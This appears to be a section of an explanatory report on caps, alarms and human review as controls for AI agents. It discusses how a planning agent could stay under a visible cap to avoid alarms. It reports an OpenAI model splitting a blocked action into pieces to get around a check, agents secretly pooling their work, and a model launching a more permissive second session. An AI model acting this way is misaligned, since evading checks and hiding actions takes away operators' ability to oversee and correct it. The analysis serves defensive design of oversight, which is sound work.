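Reaching a cap is informative if harmful runs reach it much more often than harmless ones. Take a company with 10,000 legitimate runs a day, 1% of which reach the cap, and five harmful runs. The value of the alarm depends on how the harmful agents behave:

| Harmful runs that reach the cap | Alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 105 | 4.8% |
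| 3 of 5 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0 of 5 | 100 | 0% |

Even 2.9% is nearly 60 times the rate among all runs, so an alarm would be worth investigating. But an agent that plans can stay below the cap, especially if the harness shows it how many calls remain. In the bottom row, every alarm is false and no harmful run triggers one. A company that took the lack of an alarm as a sign of safety would be worse off than one with no alarm system.

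Developers can make this harder by separating the alarm from the cap. They might tell the agent about a limit of 300 calls but have the harness privately alert a person at a lower number that varies from run to run. This is closer to Bostrom's secret tripwire than an ordinary turn cap is, but it produces more false alarms because more legitimate runs reach the lower number.

A better alarm would count something legitimate agents rarely do, such as attempting blocked actions. When OpenAI's earlier models reached a sandbox's limits, they stopped and returned to the user, while the long-running model often kept trying. A count of blocked actions would probably have distinguished the two much sooner than a count of all tool calls. An agent could avoid this alarm too, but only by giving up most of its attempts, which would also be useful.

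A limit can also count failed attempts that differ only in wording. McFadyen and colleagues used a separate model to compare an agent's successive answers, and ended the run when that model judged three or more in a row to be equivalent. This catches reworded repeats that comparing exact calls would miss, but it reintroduces the errors of a language-model monitor.

Someone also has to understand what an alarm means. In July, agents that were secretly pooling their work used an OpenAI service so heavily that it went down, but the company did not yet understand the significance of the communication between them.

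### Long runs and forgotten instructions

Long runs can weaken an agent's compliance even if the agent has no forbidden aim at the start. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After it trained the long-running model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly compliance declined or how much of it the training restored.

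The finding gives some support to shorter runs. If an agent tends to forget a restriction after ten hours, a limit of five hours avoids the problem, because the agent rereads the standing rules at the start of each new run. But a rule that the user gave only in conversation carries over only if the notes include it. A harness could instead address the forgetting directly, without interrupting the work, by keeping the user's restrictions out of the text it summarizes and repeating them to the model at intervals.

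Forgetting also explains only part of the misconduct. When the model carried out a blocked action in pieces, it told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the check, so it clearly hadn't forgotten the check. It isn't obvious that a better memory or a fresh start would have prevented this.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, added the monitor that reads whole runs, and let users see more clearly what was happening in their sessions. None of these changes capped the length of runs. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. On July 20, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. That report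 covers only this deployment, and the break-in at Hugging Face originated in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in the same month.

On the whole, this experience supports better training and review more than it supports shorter runs, but OpenAI didn't test short runs, so the comparison is incomplete. For a model without such training, limiting how long it works between reviews is a reasonable temporary measure.

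### Who recommends limits, and why

Most published advice on limits is about cost and availability. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a list of risks from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends per-user quotas, timeouts, and restrictions on the number of queued and total actions. The harms it addresses are service outages, large bills and the theft of a model by copying its answers. An outside attacker causes the harm in all six of its example scenarios. OWASP covers excessive agency, the risk of giving a system too much power to act, in a separate entry.

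*The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, goes a little further under the same heading. Its advice includes blocking recursive or runaway agents and requiring manual approval for expensive actions. The approval rule could catch a harmful action only if the action is also expensive, and publishing a confidential file, for example, costs almost nothing.

In their developer guides, the companies that make agents mostly justify limits as ways to prevent waste or accidents. Anthropic suggests a spending budget because open-ended tasks can run long, and it introduced its depth cap to stop runaway trees of sub-agents. OpenAI warns that deeper delegation can lead to repeated fan-out. Microsoft recommends few handoffs because long conversations are expensive and make models perform worse. These are good reasons to set caps, but they don't give developers grounds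 to assume that the caps would contain an agent that works against its operators.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, do present budgets as a safety control. They reviewed research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, where a wrong command can cause an outage. They propose a written contract for each level of autonomy, from an assistant that only reads data to a controller that makes changes continuously. The contract covers:

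- the tools the agent may use
- the evidence it must have before acting
- independent checks that it cannot bypass
- its execution budget
- how to introduce a change gradually and reverse it
- the records it must leave for an audit

The budget is one of the contract's six parts, and an agent with more power to change things needs stronger versions of the other five. Bilal and colleagues found that the evidence for such safeguards is strongest for agents that only read and diagnose, and much less complete for agents that make changes. The contract is a proposal based on existing practice, so it still needs testing with agents that can do real damage.

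### What a cap needs around it

A harness can enforce a cap reliably only if the agent cannot act without being counted. In one incident from OpenAI's replay, the model started a second Codex session from inside its own to use a command-line tool, and ran it in a more permissive mode than the job required. OpenAI judged this to be of low severity, and there is no sign that the model was trying to escape a limit. But a turn counter in the first session would not have included the second session's turns. A service that both sessions have to use should keep the count.

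Actions with severe consequences need their own permissions, whatever the budget. Bilal and colleagues separate the power to propose a change from the power to carry it out, as Churchill recommends for the accounting agent. Separate software can then check a new network configuration and test it on a small part of the network before applying it everywhere.

The people who renew budgets need rules that keep them from approving by reflex. A renewal might add no more than the original allowance, so that one hurried decision can't authorize a week of work. After two renewals, the decision could pass to somebody who did not request the task. Reviewers should read the harness's own record of actions, because an agent that is hiding something can leave it out of its summary. A company can also test its reviewers' attention by occasionally sending them a staged bad run, as airports test screeners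 with images of fake weapons. If reviewers approve most of the staged runs, the pauses offer little protection.

Reviewers don't have to be perfect if a harmful project needs several renewals. Suppose each review has a 30% chance of catching it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If the same person approves five times by habit, the chance of catching a problem is closer to the 30% of a single review. Sending successive renewals to different people, without telling them what the others decided, would bring the chance closer to 83%.
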